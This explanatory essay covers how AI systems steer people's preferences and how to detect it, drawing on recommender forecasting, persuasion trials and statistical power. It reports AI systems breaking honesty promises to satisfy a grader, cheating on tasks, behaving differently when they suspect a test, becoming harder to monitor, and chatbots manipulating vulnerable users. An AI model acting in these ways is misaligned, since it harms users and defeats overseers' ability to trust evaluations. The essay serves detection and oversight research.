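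$$\Delta(t) = d\big(E[\theta_t \mid \pi],\; E[\theta_t \mid \pi_0]\big),$$

and the system must satisfy

$$\Delta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{ at every step}, \qquad \sum_t \Delta(t) \le B.$$

In the original drinks example, let $\theta$ be 1 for someone who wants tea and 0 for someone who wants coffee. The neutral question leaves the average $\theta$ at 0.5, and the converting question raises it to 0.7, so $\Delta$ is 0.2. A cap of 0.1 would forbid the converting question. With a cap of 0.25 and a total budget of 1, the machine could ask it only if the effect wore off in time, because a lasting shift of 0.2 uses up the budget in five steps.

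Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far people may be from the baseline at any one time, so a system could use its whole allowance in the first step. Limiting speed would require capping the increase in $\Delta$ from one step to the next. The formula also compares averages, so a question that converts equal numbers of people in each direction has a $\Delta$ of zero and also passes the expectation test.

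The right limit depends on the baseline. Comparing a tutoring system with no teaching would penalise it for teaching successfully, so Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing it with a human tutor. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. Even a small influence can have large consequences. *Responsible Personalisation* observes that one brief interaction rarely changes behaviour for long but can affect whether someone decides to trust or adopt a robot, a decision that may be hard to undo.

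Kanwal and Tran add a rule that a system shouldn't make people's factual beliefs less accurate if those beliefs shape their preferences. This covers some manipulation that involves no lies. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone who wants to keep a person off a plane tells them about real recent crashes. The listener will probably overestimate the danger, so the rule would prohibit this. The rule doesn't apply to moral disagreements, and using it requires reliable evidence about the facts.

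Gârbacea proposes limiting which aspects of its answers a language model may adapt to its user, rather than how much the user may change. A model could freely adjust its tone and format, would need safeguards on topics that involve people's values, and could never adjust factual accuracy. These limits are easier to enforce because a developer can check the model's answers without measuring anyone's preferences. But a model that stays within them could still change people by choosing which accurate facts to present.

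### An order for applying the criteria

No criterion is sufficient alone, but a designer can apply them in an order that leaves less to judge at each step:

1. Decide whose preferences the system should serve, and from what time. Without this, nobody can say whether the drinks machine's belief of 0.7 is right.
2. Check whether the system's policy can change what it expects to learn, both on average and given facts it might discover. If it can, take the wording and order of questions out of its control, or correct for their effects.
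3. Look for paths by which the system could gain from changing people, and remove that incentive unless changing them is the purpose of the product.
4. If it is the purpose, tell people what the system will try to change, get their agreement beforehand, and let them stop.
5. Limit the total change, including side effects, and check that people's factual beliefs haven't become less accurate.
6. Have someone independent ask people afterwards what they think of the change. Regret should count against the system, but approval shouldn't be enough to clear it, because successful manipulation produces approval too.

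The second and third steps mostly require knowledge of the system and its effects, while the later steps also require evidence about what people accept. A maths tutor could pass all six steps. The drinks machine would fail the second step if it took polite answers at face value, and the third if it converted people.

The bored pupil remains a problem, because the fourth step would forbid lessons that the pupil would refuse now and be grateful for later. Most people accept parents and schools overriding a child's refusal, but would object if a company overrode an adult's. Before an AI system may override a refusal, someone has to decide for which people and in which matters later gratitude justifies it.

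## How to detect steering in a trained or deployed system

A team that already has a trained recommender or chatbot can test it for steering by answering three questions:

1. Does the system change people, compared with what would have happened without it?
2. Does it gain by changing them?
3. Would it behave differently if it did not gain?

A system steers people if the answer to all three questions is yes. If only the first answer is yes, the change is a side effect, like the drift in purchases at the simulated online shop, and removing an incentive won't fix it. If the first two answers are yes and the third is no, the system has an incentive to change people but hasn't learned to act on it, and further training might teach it to. None of the answers shows whether people would accept the change.

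### Forecasting how a recommender will change people

Developers should forecast whether a policy will harm people before releasing it, because testing it on people could cause that harm. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses logs from earlier recommenders to model how users' preferences change, then predicts how a new recommender would change them.

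The logs contain the lists that each user saw and the items they picked, but not their preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore assume a rule that connects the two. They write a user's preferences at step $t$ as a list of numbers $u_t$, and an item as a list of numbers $x$. The item's value to the user is $u_t \cdot x$, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. If all the items are equally common in the list, the chance of picking $x$ is proportional to

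$$e^{\beta\, u_t \cdot x},$$

where a higher $\beta$ means that the user picks their favourites more consistently. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Train a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from everything they have seen and picked. Adjust it until the choices those preferences imply match the choices in the logs.
2. Give the network a user's history, let the new policy produce the next list, and draw a simulated choice from it.
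3. Add that choice to the history and repeat, for many steps and many users.
4. Do the same with a baseline policy and compare the results.

They use two baselines, the user's initial preferences and how those preferences would shift under random recommendations, which they call the natural shift. The ideal comparison would be with people who could see everything on offer and choose freely, but nobody has such data. Random recommendations are only a stand-in, and these also changed people's interests on the simulated news site.

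To measure the excess, they take each item the user picks under the new policy and compare its value given the preferences the user has developed with its value given the preferences the user would have had under the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after months of political posts someone values a political post at 0.9. They valued it at 0.2 at first and would have valued it at 0.3 after a natural shift. A cookery post is worth 0.6 to them now, was worth 0.7 at first and would have been worth 0.6 after a natural shift. A system that maximises engagement shows the political post, but one that maximises the sum of the three values shows the cookery post, which totals 1.9 against 1.4. Maximising the sum penalises the shift, because it is equivalent to subtracting from engagement a third of the gap between the current value and each of the other two.

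Carroll and colleagues tested the penalty on simulated users. In what they call the oracle setting, both training and scoring used the true rules by which these users changed:

| Training | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next step only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
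| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The rise from 6.33 to 16.05 is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum. The separate columns are more informative. Without the penalty, long-run training produced a feed that the original users would have found worthless. The penalty fixed this, but engagement fell by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that a slight expense, but a company whose revenue depends on clicks may disagree.

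A real designer doesn't know the true rules, so the researchers repeated the test using the network's forecasts instead. Under the true rules, the recommender trained on forecasts scored 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The penalised recommender also scored higher under the forecasts, but the unpenalised one scored 7.17, more than double its true score. The method therefore identified the better of the two policies, but a company that released any policy with a forecast score above 7 would have released the worse one too.

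### What the forecast takes from simulated users

Carroll and colleagues designed the experiment so that a system could earn more reward by changing users' preferences. The simulated users all started with similar preferences. In some regions of the space of possible preferences, users chose more consistently, which made them easier to satisfy. Long-run training pushed users towards one of these regions. Next-step training pushed them the same way but less far, and their natural drift was towards the opposite region. The researchers adapted the rules for how users change from an economic theory in which people adopt preferences that are convenient for them. Real people also change because they learn about the world, and a network would probably need much more data, and more varied data, to capture that.

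The data in the experiment came from a mixture of earlier policies, so the network was trained on users' responses to different kinds of feed. But a company whose logs all come from one recommender has no record of how users respond to a very different one, so the forecast is mostly extrapolation.

The larger difficulty is that nobody can look up a real person's preferences to check the forecast. A company can check whether the network predicts choices, and in the simulation the accuracy of those predictions revealed when the assumed link between preferences and choices was wrong. But a network can predict clicks well with a wrong model of why people click. The penalty also counts a change only if it alters the value of items that users pick. If a feed made someone hostile to a group that it never showed again, the penalty would miss that hostility.

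### Finding out whether the change pays

The table above also helps answer the second question. The long-run recommender without a penalty scored 7.49 in engagement with the users it had changed, but the same items scored −1.09 for users with natural preferences. Nearly all of its engagement therefore depended on the change. The comparison somewhat overstates the gain from changing users, because users with natural preferences would have picked other items from the lists.

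With real people, a company could measure the gain in two stages. It would randomly assign users to the new recommender or the old one for, say, six months. Then it would show both groups the new recommender's feed, with the ranking frozen so that it no longer adapts to anyone. Both groups would then see the same posts, so if the group that had used the new recommender clicked more, the difference would come from how the two recommenders had changed users over the six months.

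Users who quit can bias the comparison. If the new recommender drives away everyone who dislikes it, the remaining users will click more on average even if nobody's tastes have changed. The company should count everyone it originally assigned and give those who left a score of zero. It can then separately examine the people who stayed, though they are no longer a random sample.

### Training a twin that can't influence anyone

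Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploited user tampering suggests how to answer the third question. It compares a system with one trained in a world where recommendations don't affect later preferences. A team with a forecasting model can simulate that world. The team trains one recommender on simulated users who react to what they see, and a second, with the same algorithm and settings, on simulated users whose preferences follow the natural shift whatever they see. It then gives both recommenders the same user histories and compares what they recommend.

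Training is partly random, so the team should train several systems of each kind. Suppose it predicts that recommenders that can influence users will show more polarising posts than their twins that can't, and it trains five of each. If the ability to influence users made no difference, there would be only a 1 in 252 chance that all five showed more polarising posts than every twin.

A difference between the two recommenders may be harmless, so the team has to read the recommendations to find out how the system uses its influence. The comparison also depends on how realistic the simulated users are. If they lack a weakness that real people have, neither recommender can learn to exploit it, and the two will look alike. Krueger's unit tests take less work and can be run first, because they show whether a training set-up would produce a system that acts on such an incentive at all.

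### When the grader and the users want different things

Few teams can afford to train a large language model several times, but they can change what a finished model has learned about its own training and see whether its behaviour changes too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to measure *reward-seeking*, which it defines as how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. The work is a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception.

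A reward-seeking model and one that serves its users behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want, so ordinary tests can't separate them. Højmark and colleagues create a conflict between the grader and users by training two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards one way of writing code and users prefer another. In the second copy's documents, the two ways of writing code are swapped. Both copies then do the same tasks.

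The documents must describe parties whose preferences conflict. In early experiments, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred what the others wanted. A model told that the grader rewards a style might infer that users like it too, so if it adopts the style, it may be trying to serve users. One model, trained beforehand to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from its documents that European law required a certain style. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

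Let $R_1$ be the rate of some behaviour when the grader rewards it and the other party wants the opposite, and $R_2$ the rate when the roles are reversed. The measure is

$$\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

The measure is positive if the model sides with the grader. It uses log odds so that it isn't compressed when a behaviour is already very common or very rare.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the test identified the right party each time. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish the job only by breaking the promise. The rates of broken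 promises were:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. Only the gap between the two conditions is meaningful, because the documents mention honesty so often that they made the early version more honest under both.

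Reading the model's written reasoning cannot replace this test. In the researchers' own evaluations, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted to satisfy it in 39–42%.

These results all concern programming. To test for steering, a tester could keep the design but replace the coding style with behaviour towards people. One copy's documents would describe graders who reward agreement and users who want to hear about their mistakes. The other copy's documents would describe graders who reward pointing out mistakes and users who want agreement. If the two copies flattered users at very different rates, the model's candour would depend on what it thought was rewarded.

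A small gap would not rule out steering, because the test detects only models that represent the grader. Meta's chatbot that learned to say goodbye too often may have acquired only a habit, which can persist whatever the model believes about its grader. The invented documents may also have little effect. Højmark and colleagues found that on some tasks the models seldom recalled the documents' content.

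### Trials with people

Randomised trials can show whether a deployed system changes its users, and they don't require a model of how people work. The longest trial of covert influence by a chatbot so far was an eight-week study in which 3,160 people were randomly assigned to three groups (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). The first group used a chatbot instructed to argue quietly against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used the same chatbot without that instruction. The third did too, and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

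Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

Those survey experiments do show large effects. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems beat championship debaters and professional canvassers across 18,978 conversations, and were nearly three times as effective as canvassers at raising money for charity. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven leading models outperformed campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive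 and Grok the least, so results for one model don't carry over to another. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to how much information it delivers and how fast. A passing remark in a conversation about something else can't convey much information, which may be why covert argument had so little effect.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and argues that the persuasive power found in studies has not shown up in the world. That is a fair challenge to forecasts of mass persuasion, but it is weaker evidence against steering, for two reasons. First, researchers instructed the chatbots in these studies to persuade and chose the topics. A system trained on users' approval could instead find whatever works on each user, on subjects they bring up themselves, such as their relationships. Second, the comparison group in the eight-week trial used an ordinary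 chatbot. If ordinary chatbots already steer people, both groups were steered, and the trial would not show it.

Baselines are often missing after release. When nearly everyone uses a system, few non-users remain to show what would have happened without it, and those few are unusual. A company can avoid this problem by keeping a random group of users on an older version from the day of release.

### Measuring a shift in belief

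Many trials measure *belief shift*, a person's answer after the conversation minus their answer before it. If a system pushes some people's answers up and others' down, the shifts cancel in a plain average. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) therefore codes answers so that a positive shift always means movement in the direction the AI was arguing. If nobody told the system which way to argue, the tester has to predict that direction for each user beforehand, for example by forecasting what would raise the system's reward.

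Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, used belief shift to test a defence. They had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly pursuing a harmful goal. Some of these people used an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation, and their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's goal. Because the interface had shown them which way the chatbot was pushing, some of that reduction may come from people being less willing to report a shift. A neutral follow-up some weeks later would be a useful check.

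Asking people whether they felt manipulated works much less well. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The model changed average belief substantially in both directions. People whose belief it had increased rated it as more informative and collaborative than those whose belief it had reduced, and reported more trust in AI. A tester who relied on user ratings would therefore have preferred the version that misled people.

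A tester should also look at the largest changes in belief as well as the average change. In that experiment, neither side had a consistent advantage on average, but arguments against the theories produced more of the very large changes.

### When only a few users change

The simulated chatbot that harmed only the gameable 2% of its users would be very hard to catch with an ordinary trial. Suppose a deployed chatbot shifts 2% of its users by 20 percentage points on a yes-or-no question, so that one in five of them changes their answer, and doesn't affect anyone else. The average shift across all users is 0.02 × 20, or 0.4 percentage points.

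Let $f$ be the fraction of people affected, $d$ the shift among them, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of people's answers. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, a trial needs roughly

$$n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{(f d)^2}$$

people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. (Statisticians call this chance the trial's power.) If opinion is evenly divided and the answers count as 0 or 100, $\sigma$ is 50. The number of people then depends on how well the tester can pick out those affected:

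| Share of the people tested who are affected | Average shift | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (all users) | 0.4 points | 245,000 |
| 10% | 2 points | 9,800 |
| 50% | 10 points | 390 |
| 100% (affected users only) | 20 points | 98 |

Because the fraction is squared, a group where it is 50 times as large needs only 1/2,500 as many people. Asking everyone the same question beforehand also reduces the number needed. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.9, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the required sample from 245,000 people to about 47,000, which is still more than most researchers can recruit.

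The eight-week trial was far too small to rule out an effect of this kind. If its three groups were about equal, each had about 1,050 people. Without adjusting for earlier answers, groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 6 percentage points or more. The trial's estimate of 1 point could mean that everyone became slightly more likely to change their mind, or that one user in twenty became 20 points more likely to.

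A tester who doesn't know which users are affected can name several candidate groups in advance and test each one. Testing 20 groups requires a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, which raises the number of people needed from the affected group from 98 to about 190 in each condition. If that group makes up 2% of users, a random sample of some 9,300 people per condition will contain enough of them. This works only if the affected group is among the 20. The simulated chatbot learned to target users by their favourite colour, which few testers would think to include.

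To help find the group, a tester can send a chatbot identical messages with different user profiles or conversation histories attached, and see which details change its advice. This takes no human participants, so the tester can try thousands of details and then recruit people who match the ones that change the advice. Standard benchmarks usually include no information about the user, so the chatbot has no cue to act on, and adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help. That is presumably one reason the simulated chatbots could improve on public tests of sycophancy while they continued to harm the users they targeted.

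### Models that suspect a test

Tests run before release are a reliable guide only if the system behaves the same way afterwards. There is little reason to doubt this for a recommender that only ranks posts, but recent language models often recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a concrete choice. The figure was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. According to the post, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers can't tell how much to discount the results.

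One way to estimate how much a model's behaviour changes when it knows it is being tested is to run the same test with and without a statement that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the results of adding one line to tell models that they were in a benchmark measuring their behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work on one task. The 34% may understate cheating in real use, because Fable 5.2 could have suspected a test without being told. It almost never cheated in most of the tasks designed to tempt it, but it did exploit the flaws in an ordinary programming task.

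The contrastive test has the same weakness if the tester states the conflict in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues show one model choosing the users' preference because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice. Teaching the beliefs through documents makes the test less obvious, though a capable model might still find the task itself suspicious.

Monitoring a model in use avoids some of these problems, but it is getting harder too. Developers typically have one AI system review the actions and written reasoning of another. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, draws on the institute's own tests of models before release and concludes that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening.

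A model is less likely to detect that it is being tested in trials with people, provided that the participants use the chatbot for their own purposes. Their conversations look like ordinary use, and researchers can ask about their beliefs in a separate survey that the chatbot has no access to. An experiment that assigns the topic and asks participants for their opinion just before the chat gives the model many more clues that it is being tested.
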